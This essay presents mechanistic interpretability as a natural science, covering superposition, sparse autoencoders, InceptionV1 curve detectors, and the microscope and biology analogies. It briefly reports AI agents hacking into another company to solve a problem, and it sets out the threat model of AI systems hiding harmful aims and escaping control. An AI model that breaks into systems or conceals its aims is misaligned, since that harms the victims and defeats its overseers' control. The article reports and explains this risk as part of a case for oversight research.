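# Interpretability as a Natural Science of Neural Networks: How the Pitch Recruits Researchers

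## What interpretability is and whom the natural-science pitch addresses

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. One part of it, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a network's output. Many of the field's founders entered it because they feared that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and some researchers still stay for that reason. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger, according to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (Smartmania). Scientists who do not share this fear would need a different reason to join.

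Advocates of the field argue that a trained network is a new kind of object, as open to discovery as a cell or a brain, and that curiosity is reason enough to study it. This case for joining, which does not depend on the fear, is the natural-science pitch. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made an early version of it. To judge the pitch, a reader needs some idea of what a network is and what a researcher finds inside one.

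### A working system that nobody wrote

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, takes in a photograph and returns a guess at what the photograph shows. Between the two lie layers of neurons. A neuron in this sense is a small calculation. It takes the numbers that neurons in the previous layer have produced, multiplies each by a fixed number, the weight, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation:

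a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. If the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −0.8, and b is zero, the neuron's activation is 0.2. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −0.6 and the neuron outputs zero. One neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

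A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, start the weights at random values, and have the program feed the network labelled photographs. After each batch, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network can tell a hundred kinds of dog apart, although no one has written a rule for recognising a dog. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are grown more than they are built, a phrase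 he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah.

Researchers can inspect every weight in a trained neural network, which they can't do with the connections in any brain. Understanding the weights is harder. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what the two activations represent. Olah treats this point as central to interpretability in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

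### One neuron, three meanings

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied neurons by starting with an image of random noise and altering it step by step to raise a neuron's activation. This usually yields one picture per neuron. When they added a term that rewarded differences among a set of pictures, they got cats, foxes and cars for neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. Three years later, Olah and colleagues, who label the neuron 4e:55, described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The later description omits foxes and adds cat legs, which suggests how much judgement goes into naming what a neuron does.

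A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "cat face" or "front of a car". The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each feature, and some neurons come close to this. Neuron 4e:55 is instead polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The images that excite it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that it responds to a property these things share, such as a curve common to bonnets and muzzles, though the appendix to *Feature Visualization* says that when neurons in this layer react to several concepts, those concepts usually look alike.

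Researchers therefore look for features in directions as well as in single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so 4e:55 might be only one of many neurons that together represent "front of a car". Olah admits that the definition of a feature is not firm. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and there is nothing odd about 4e:55. If only properties that people can put into words count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not.

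A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron two layers before 4e:55 that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers with car windows at the top. An investigator who can name the features at both ends of a connection can read this off the incoming weights. Polysemantic neurons make this harder because a single weight between two neurons with three meanings each stands for nine possible relations, which an investigator cannot separate by looking at the weight. If an investigator switches 4e:55 off, a change in the network's output could come from losing the neuron's response to cats or its response to cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives this tangling of causes as the reason polysemantic neurons are hard to test by intervention.

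The usual hypothesis for why training produces such a neuron is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. InceptionV1 may be an example. One layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer does not, and the car feature is instead spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

Geometry shows how this can work without losing the information. For example, a layer of only two neurons, whose activations may for simplicity be negative, can store three features: cat face, car front and cat leg. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two. To read a feature back, we project the layer's activity onto that feature's arrow and replace a negative result with zero. When only a car front is present, the car arrow reads 1 and the other two read −½,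 which becomes zero, so two neurons can store three features without error if only one is present at a time. When two features are present, each reads ½. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every feature reads zero.

Superposition therefore causes little interference as long as the features that share neurons seldom occur together. A layer of n neurons allows only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may still keep dedicated neurons for its most frequent or important features. The superposition hypothesis explains neuron 4e:55's response to cars better than its response to cat legs, since cat faces and cat legs often appear in the same photograph.

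To undo the mixture, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. It expands a layer's activations into a much longer list of candidate features and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average, in the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives:

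‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ‖enc(x)‖₁

The activations are x, the list of features is enc(x), and dec turns the list back into activations. The left-hand term penalises differences between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in the list, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the method succeeds on the layer that contains neuron 4e:55, a photograph of a parked car should activate the entry for car fronts and leave the entry for cat faces at zero, even though both cars and cats activate that neuron.

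Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried this on the early layers of the same network. One neuron there, a simpler relative of 4e:55, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the tool had failed and trained more autoencoders with a higher λ. The mixed feature shrank and the other two grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents such results as examples, not as a systematic test. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since applied the method to parts of the later layers, including mixed4e. The problem is much larger in language models. Anthropic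 found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

### The argument the pitch does without

The catastrophe argument starts from the fact that companies are building AI systems that act with growing independence and may come to surpass people at most of the things that confer power. Because these systems acquire their aims through training, their makers cannot be sure what those aims are, and a system with harmful aims might conceal them. If such a system were capable enough, people could permanently lose control of it, and in the worst case everyone could die. On this view, interpretability matters because examining a system's internals might expose deception that cannot be detected from its behaviour.

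Many prominent AI scientists endorse at least the outline. They signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Researchers at large are more divided. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from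 artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In a later round, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, Smartmania reports, though only about a tenth of the people approached replied.

An audience of scientists will therefore include people whom this argument does not recruit, for different reasons. Some reject it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that a claim nobody can disprove resembles a religious one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the biology because a lethal virus has to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and most attempts would fail. Both objections appear in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Such skepticism is fairly common.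 *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

Other listeners are undecided. In Field's survey 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but people who hold both are unlikely to change careers because of them. Amodei could sympathise both with those who found the argument compelling and with those who found it laughable, because it rested on theory, with no solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking. Since he wrote that, the undecided have had more to consider. In the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to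 the L.A. Times.

Other people accept the argument but choose their work based on the methods they already know, the colleagues they like, or a problem they cannot leave alone. There may be many of them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In Field's sample, 77% endorsed concern, but about 9% worked in AI safety. This evidence is rough, partly because people can endorse concern without accepting the whole argument. Only a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, so the 9% cannot be generalised to the profession.

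The survey's least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety, which suggests to Field that advocates should begin by explaining those concepts better. Doing so might well persuade some people who reject the argument or hesitate over it. It has little to offer someone who already accepts the argument but works on something else, whereas the natural-science pitch at least addresses the criteria such a person uses to choose what to work on.

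### Three jobs for a comparison

Advocates make the pitch largely by comparing a network to an organism, their tools to the microscope, and their method to neuroscience. Such a comparison can serve three separate purposes.

Comparing a neural network to an organism can be a way of describing the network. Used this way, the comparison implies that the network has parts with functions, that these arose without a designer, and perhaps that similar parts recur across networks. These claims may be right or wrong, and other comparisons compete with them. Olah has also likened a network's weights to a compiled computer program, its activations to the program's memory, and interpretability to reverse engineering. In that comparison, the neuron 4e:55 is a badly laid out piece of memory, with one location used for several unrelated variables.

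A comparison can also set a standard of evidence. Olah and colleagues observed in 2020 that interpretability had no agreed way of judging its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, but the essay proposed the standard of natural science, which is to make falsifiable claims about a particular network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. For example, if neuron 4e:55 helps InceptionV1 recognise cars, then weakening the connections that carry its signal towards the car categories should make the network worse at recognising cars. This test does not require a network to resemble an organism, and programmers follow much the same rule when they debug software.

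A comparison with natural science can also attract researchers. Olah and colleagues invite readers who share their questions to join an open collaboration, and Amodei tells neuroscientists that data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones. Success in recruiting depends on who joins and who stays, so an inaccurate comparison may work as well as an accurate one. Recruits also don't have to accept everything a comparison implies. A scientist who shares Khlaaf's objection to the catastrophe argument could join to work on claims that experiments can refute, without ever forming an opinion on whether a network resembles a cell.

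## The microscope: discovery as a reason to join

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues open by arguing that many turning points in the history of science came when a new tool let researchers see the world in finer detail. Microscopes showed cells, and cell biology followed. X-ray crystallography helped to show the structure of DNA, and molecular biology followed. They add that a new instrument can also change what scientists study, since cell biology is a different inquiry from careful zoology. They suggest that neural networks may have reached a similar point, on a more modest scale. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They asked what would happen if researchers instead spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights.

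The essay returns to the microscope at the end to reassure people already in the field. Olah and colleagues write that the instrument languished for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Interpretability researchers worry that others find their work too qualitative to count as science, and the essay's answer is that the discovery of the cell was qualitative too. This argument is weak because it rests on one success picked out in hindsight. Newcomers can still learn from it that careful description is a respectable way to start.

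Between the two passages, Olah and colleagues use Theodor Schwann as an example of being usefully wrong. In 1839 Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims and found the third badly mistaken. Olah and colleagues offer three speculative claims in the same spirit: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a hypothesis they call universality. They say the claims might be false and are also meant as advice about how to study a network.

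The essay then invites readers to help. Distill, the online journal that published it, set up a series of short articles on single circuits or small families of features, which are narrower topics than most machine-learning papers cover. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and the organisers thought a group could work through them one by one. They offered small projects to anyone who asked in an open chat channel. The channel had more than 300 members when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published *Curve Detectors* later in 2020, and more than 600 by January 2021, when much the same team published *Curve Circuits*. Membership is a weak measure of recruitment, because joining takes almost no effort and the count doesn't show who joined or whether they did any research.

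The essay never cites AI risk as a reason to do interpretability research. It comes closest when it remarks that, if universality fails, researchers would have to concentrate on a few "models of particular societal importance". Olah already had safety reasons for the work. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. The most important was inspecting a system for dangerous habits before releasing it. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but stresses that it is his own interpretation. Olah may have left these reasons out of the essay to reach a wider audience, or because the essay had another subject.

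### Claims that can fail

The section on natural science starts from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a community shares a paradigm, from periods in which it has none and researchers struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues place interpretability in such a period, which is why its researchers borrow standards from neighbouring fields.

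Benchmarks, which score every method on a common task, come from deep learning, and user studies come from human-computer interaction research. Both measure whether a method is useful, but the natural-science standard is whether a statement about a network is true. An explanation of a neuron could be false even if it satisfied every user in a study.

Olah and colleagues suggest that few researchers had worked this way because a whole network is too complicated for anyone to say much about it that is reliably true. Circuits avoid this difficulty because they are small, often fewer than a dozen features. Judging research by falsifiable claims instead of benchmarks also helps scientists from outside machine learning. It rewards good experimental design more than the engineering of better methods, and a biologist already knows how to design experiments.

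### Seven arguments about ten neurons

Olah and colleagues work through curve detectors more fully than any other example. In mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, ten neurons seem to respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Researchers generally accept that networks detect edges, but in 2020 many doubted that they detect anything more meaningful than texture. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves as a modest step beyond edges, one that might persuade the doubters.

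Their case begins with feature visualization, which produces images of curves for all ten neurons. It does so even when the method rewards variety, though the same reward exposed the several meanings of neuron 4e:55. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which is evidence that the neurons aren't just responding to something that accompanies curves. For example, many of the photographs that most activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so without the visualizations one might mistake it for a clock detector.

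An image built to activate a neuron as strongly as possible may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, so the second argument uses photographs from the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or none. The strongest activations came from curves, which makes a common second trigger unlikely. Weaker activations were more mixed, and Cammarata and colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total activation. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, because a closer analysis revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had marked as having none. That is plausible, but it also means that when the labels conflicted with the neuron's activations, the team tended to treat the labels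 as wrong.

The third argument uses drawings because photographs differ in many ways at once, whereas an experimenter can change the colour, radius or orientation of a drawn curve and hold everything else constant. Colour and brightness had little effect on the neurons, which responded much less to straight lines and sharp corners than to curves. This rules out the idea that they respond to some surface property of curved objects. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The same experiment also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

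For the fourth argument, the researchers rotated photographs and found that as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation started responding. This is hard to explain if the ten neurons are unrelated detectors that happen to look alike.

Olah and colleagues credit visual neuroscience with the methods behind the second, third and fourth arguments. The fourth relies on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, describes them as a standard method in neuroscience. Neuroscientists had also independently reached a related result. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) examined single units of an image-recognition network as they would cells in a brain, and found many that responded to the curvature of an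 object's boundary wherever it appeared.

The remaining arguments depend on reading the weights:

- **How the network builds the feature.** Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of the same orientation, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. The researchers saw no sign of a second route to activation, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.
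- **What the network does with it.** Later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve neurons as inputs. This makes it unlikely that the response to curves is a by-product with no role in the network.
- **Whether the explanation is enough to rebuild it.** The team set all the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. If the account had left out something essential, the copy should have failed. In *Curve Circuits* the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

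A successful copy shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 may still do something more, and Olah and colleagues concede that all seven tests could have missed a rare second trigger.

The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months exploring what they call a "fractal of beauty and structure". Studying 10,000 neurons at that rate would take a very long time, though they add that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance. The months of work may appeal to people who went into science because they enjoy looking closely.

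### Predicting the effect of an edit

The essay's most demanding test is to predict what a change to a network's weights will do, then make the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curve neuron receives a weight of 2 from a simpler detector of the same orientation and −2 from one of the opposite orientation. A clean curve activates only the matching detector, at 1, so the neuron's activation is 2. An S-shaped line activates both detectors at 1, so their contributions cancel and the neuron outputs zero. An investigator who thinks the negative weight suppresses opposing curves can predict that deleting it will leave the response to the clean curve at 2 and raise the response to the S from zero to 2.

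With two inputs, the prediction is simple arithmetic, and Olah and colleagues point out that claims about very small circuits become mathematics. A real curve neuron has many other inputs, any of which might make the prediction wrong, so the edit is a test. If the neuron's response to a clean curve fell sharply, the investigator would have misunderstood what the weight did.

The essay mostly proposes this test rather than performing it. Its other main example is a circuit in which separate pathways handle dog heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and then feed neurons that respond to both. If this is right, cutting the left-hand pathway should make those neurons worse at detecting left-facing heads but not right-facing ones. Olah and colleagues left the editing to a future article, and they note that other connections bypass the two pathways, so the cut might have only a partial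 effect. A prediction of "somewhat worse" is much easier to meet than a specific number. Even a precise prediction that proved correct would cover only a tiny part of the model. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to break claims about a model's whole behaviour into claims about circuits, but they offer this only as a possibility.

### Looking into the network, or through it

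"Microscope" has two meanings in this literature, and they appeal to different people. In 2020 OpenAI, where Olah then worked, released Microscope, a public collection of images showing what activates each significant layer and neuron of several vision models. The announcement calls these models "model organisms", by analogy with the few species that biologists study in depth. Every neuron has its own link, so if a researcher claims that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone can look at all three and judge the claim.

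The tool cut the time needed to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds. OpenAI says this speed was essential to finding the high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image region and coarse detail on the other. These neurons probably help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected them and found them simple once understood, so they are a good example of the discoveries the pitch promises. OpenAI also advertises that the field is easy to enter. Interpretability needs comparatively little computing power, and the collection saves newcomers the hundreds of hours of processor time needed to make the images.

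Microscope AI treats the network as an instrument for studying the world, rather than as the object of study. Hubinger describes the idea as training a model to predict a large body of data, never letting it act, and then inspecting what it has learned. A user of a microscope version of Google Translate would want the linguistic knowledge that the program must contain in order to translate, rather than the translation itself. Olah has compared this to using a telescope, where the user learns something about telescopes but far more about the stars.

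The proposal began as a safety measure that might let people gain much of the value of advanced AI without building systems that pursue their own goals. According to Hubinger, Olah doubted that it could compete with such systems and had more hope for other uses of interpretability. That doubt does not matter to a linguist who wants to know what a translation model has learned about grammar, because the model only has to be informative.

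OpenAI's tool suits people who want to study the network itself. Hubinger says Olah had neuroscientists and systems biologists in mind as recruits, because they already know how to study circuits and recurring patterns. Microscope AI should appeal more to scientists who study something other than networks and have more data than theory. They would also be harder to satisfy. A researcher who studies networks can publish a finding about a neuron without being able to explain it, but a linguist has to know whether a pattern comes from the language, the network or the method that extracted it.

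### Checking the lens

A good microscope shows cells that were there before anyone looked. The comparison works fairly well for single neurons, which exist whether or not anyone studies them, but researchers still have to decide what to call each one. Cammarata and colleagues describe neuron 4a:406, which looks like a curve detector with confusing secondary responses until one notices that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. They concede that the choice between "curve" and "cup" is partly subjective.

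A sparse autoencoder produces the units that researchers then name, and Gorton's experiments on curve detectors showed that its settings affect which units appear. In his telescope passage, Olah observes that a flaw in a lens becomes obvious beside a better lens. Nobody has a better instrument for features, so researchers have had to look for flaws by repeating the measurement, running the tool on networks that have learned nothing, and damaging the tool on purpose.

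Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the measurement. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Only 42% were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times the size, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features still appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a researcher who looked at only one run would have no reason to distrust them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's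 activity, but that researchers should not treat its output as the list of features the model truly uses.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide the second check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model then described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the randomized models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. However, features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve some of the structure of the text that passes through it, in which case the autoencoder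 is finding real structure that has little to do with what the model learned. Their scoring method is close to an automated version of the second curve argument, which relied on examples from the dataset, so the result is a good reason to want the other six arguments as well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK found nearly all of them and the others almost none, so the failure depends heavily on the autoencoder's design.

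They then restricted autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a real language model, by forcing each feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random direction from which it started. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. In a test of causal editing, such as changing the country the model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The restriction leaves some room to learn, and that learning contributes something, since the editing score fell to about 0.6 when the researchers fixed the directions completely. But 0.8 is above the threshold at which Paulo and Belrose count two features as the same, so by their measure a nearly random set of directions did about as well as a trained one on two standard benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, not as a verdict on autoencoders.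 It lends some support to the essay's preference for testing particular claims over comparing scores.

Defenders of the method reply that much of the inconsistency is avoidable. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report that well-designed TopK autoencoders on a language model reach a consistency of 0.80 between runs. This figure is the average similarity between matched features, so it isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is a share of features.

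In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They found that a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features responded mostly to fragments of words and punctuation. They also mattered less to the model's predictions, which suffered little even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run, but each run divided that region differently. On this evidence, autoencoders reliably find the same region and many of the same features, at least in GPT-2. These figures come from the main experiment, in which each autoencoder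 had about 16,000 features, though the researchers also varied the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as autoencoders grow.

A grid may also be the wrong thing to look for. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie along curved surfaces in a model's activity, and that an autoencoder often splits such a surface among separate features. They recommend searching for groups of features that belong together. The curve detectors are such a group. Ten neurons divide the continuous range of orientations among themselves, so a full account of any one of them has to mention the other nine. The network itself made that division, but when an autoencoder produces a similar set of features, a researcher has to find out whether the division comes from the model or from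 the autoencoder.

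## The biology of models: networks studied as grown organisms

While the microscope comparison concerns the researcher's tools, comparing a network to an organism is a claim about the network itself, starting with how it came to exist.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces its study of a commercial language model by comparing evolution with gradient descent, the procedure that sets a network's weights through many small corrections. Both processes are simple to describe. In evolution, organisms vary, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and some organisms leave more offspring than others. But nobody could deduce from these descriptions that evolution would produce a kidney, or gradient descent a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Co-author Josh Batson told students in a Stanford lecture of the same title that interpretability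 is to neural networks as biology is to living systems.

Mutations arise without regard to their effects, whereas gradient descent calculates which change to each weight would help. Olah points out in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) that people also design some of a network's structure. Engineers usually decide where an image network will reuse the same weights, but evolution produced bodies with repeated segments by itself. These differences do little to weaken the argument, which only requires the process to be so simple that understanding it doesn't reveal what it will produce. If that is right, researchers have to look inside a network to learn what is there, though they may not be able to make sense of what they find.

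Olah also uses the parallel to answer a common complaint that the success of deep learning is scientifically boring, because engineers stack up layers, make the model bigger and watch the error fall, and clever ideas often turn out to be unnecessary. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known statement of this. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, replies that deep learning has "a kind of biological beauty". A theorem or a law of physics is elegant in its statement, but Olah finds the elegance of deep learning, like the beauty of the natural world, in the structure that a simple procedure generates. Sutton's lesson has also applied to interpretability's own tools. Batson told the students that his team spent a few months on ingenious ways of extracting features before finding that a plain sparse autoencoder, trained at a larger scale, did better.

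### What the parallels are good for

Olah, who describes himself as a layman in biology, lists about a dozen parallels in his 2021 note and says readers should take them with "a big grain of salt". Some mainly supply a name. He compares a polysemantic neuron to a pleiotropic gene, which has several unrelated effects. He likens the distinctive patterns of weights in a network's later layers to tissues, and the researchers who describe them to the anatomists who performed the first dissections.

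Other analogies suggest questions. If a model is an ecosystem and its features are species, two circuits that compute nearly the same thing compete for a niche. As the better one reduces the error, training stops reinforcing the other, whose neurons become available for something else. Olah asks whether larger models support more "biodiversity", meaning more features with similar roles, or larger and more complex circuits. Researchers could investigate this by comparing models of different sizes.

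Circuit motifs come closest to giving biologists a method they can bring to interpretability. Genes switch one another on and off, and biologists who map these interactions look for small recurring patterns called motifs. One is the toggle switch, in which two genes suppress each other and each sustains itself. Olah sees a version of it in the InceptionV1 circuit whose pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other. He reports that recognising another motif, in which a family of features repeats at different orientations, can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. But many standard methods for finding motifs assume that most possible connections are absent. In a neural network most are present, so a systems biologist would bring a useful idea but would have to rebuild the tools for applying it.

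### A world where every species has different organelles

Olah compares universality, the recurrence of features and circuits across networks, to convergent evolution, in which species independently evolve the same trait, as bats and dolphins did with echolocation. *Zoom In* uses a thought experiment to explain why universality matters, and Olah quotes it at length in his 2023 essay. If the cells of every species had a completely different set of organelles and proteins, would biologists still study cells in general, or would they study only a few species that mattered for some other reason?

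A biologist who works out what mitochondria do in a mouse has also learned something about elephants, because the two species share this machinery. Findings about neural networks carry over in the same way only if universality holds, meaning that different networks form similar features. If it fails, researchers who spent months on curve detectors learned only about one image network from 2014. If it holds in its strongest form, they were filling in an entry in what *Zoom In* calls a "periodic table of visual features", and that entry will also apply to the next model engineers build. The natural-science pitch depends heavily on universality. Without it, interpretability would resemble the reverse engineering of particular products, and researchers would have to choose those products for their importance to society. That justification is much closer to the arguments about consequences that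 the pitch tries to avoid.

The 2021 note distinguishes three kinds of convergence between networks. Two networks may share an ability, such as recognising dogs, which is unsurprising when engineers trained both to do it. Two networks that share an internal feature are more like unrelated species that evolved the same chemical. Olah compares a shared circuit, in which the implementation also matches, to the same mutation arising twice.

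The oldest evidence for shared features comes from vision networks. By 2021 Olah had found high-low frequency detectors in every vision network he had studied. But some of the largest networks seemed to divide the job among more specialised detectors. One had a detector for medium against low frequencies and another for high against medium. A catalogue of features would therefore have to allow for entries that split into several as models grow.

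More recent work compares whole networks. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay that argues for borrowing from physics, cites evidence that researchers can line up the internal representations of different networks using a linear transformation (roughly, rotating and stretching). It also cites Mao and colleagues' (2024) finding that many networks follow paths through the same low-dimensional region as they train. The essay takes such results as support for the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that models converge on a common statistical picture of the world. They are weaker support for universality in Olah's sense, because networks can share an overall geometry and still divide it into different features. Repeated runs of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 showed something similar, dividing the same model's representations into different features.

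The clearest evidence against universal circuits comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues review research on small networks trained to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Liu and colleagues found that such networks learn to represent numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues explained how the networks then add using an algorithm called the Clock, but Zhong and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, the Pizza, for some architectures. If both accounts are right, networks can represent numbers in the same way but add them with different circuits. In large language models, Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics" with no single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find the Clock among the mechanisms. It is hard to tell how much these accounts differ because of the models and how much because of the methods used to study them.

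Failing to find matching features is also only weak evidence that they don't exist. Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders often found different features in the same model, so a mismatch between two models may come from the autoencoders. The evidence is consistent with Olah's expectation that universality holds "to at least some extent", but it doesn't yet support a periodic table of features.

### From Dallas to Austin

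Lindsey and colleagues offer the most detailed example of what a biologist of models does. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other transformers, it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. Its attention layers move information between token positions. Its other main layers, called MLP layers, contain neurons that process the information at each position. Because these neurons are typically polysemantic, a reader would learn very little from a diagram of their connections.

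The team therefore built a stand-in for the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and used these features in place of the model's MLP neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing a layer's activity. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of later layers as well as its own, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies.

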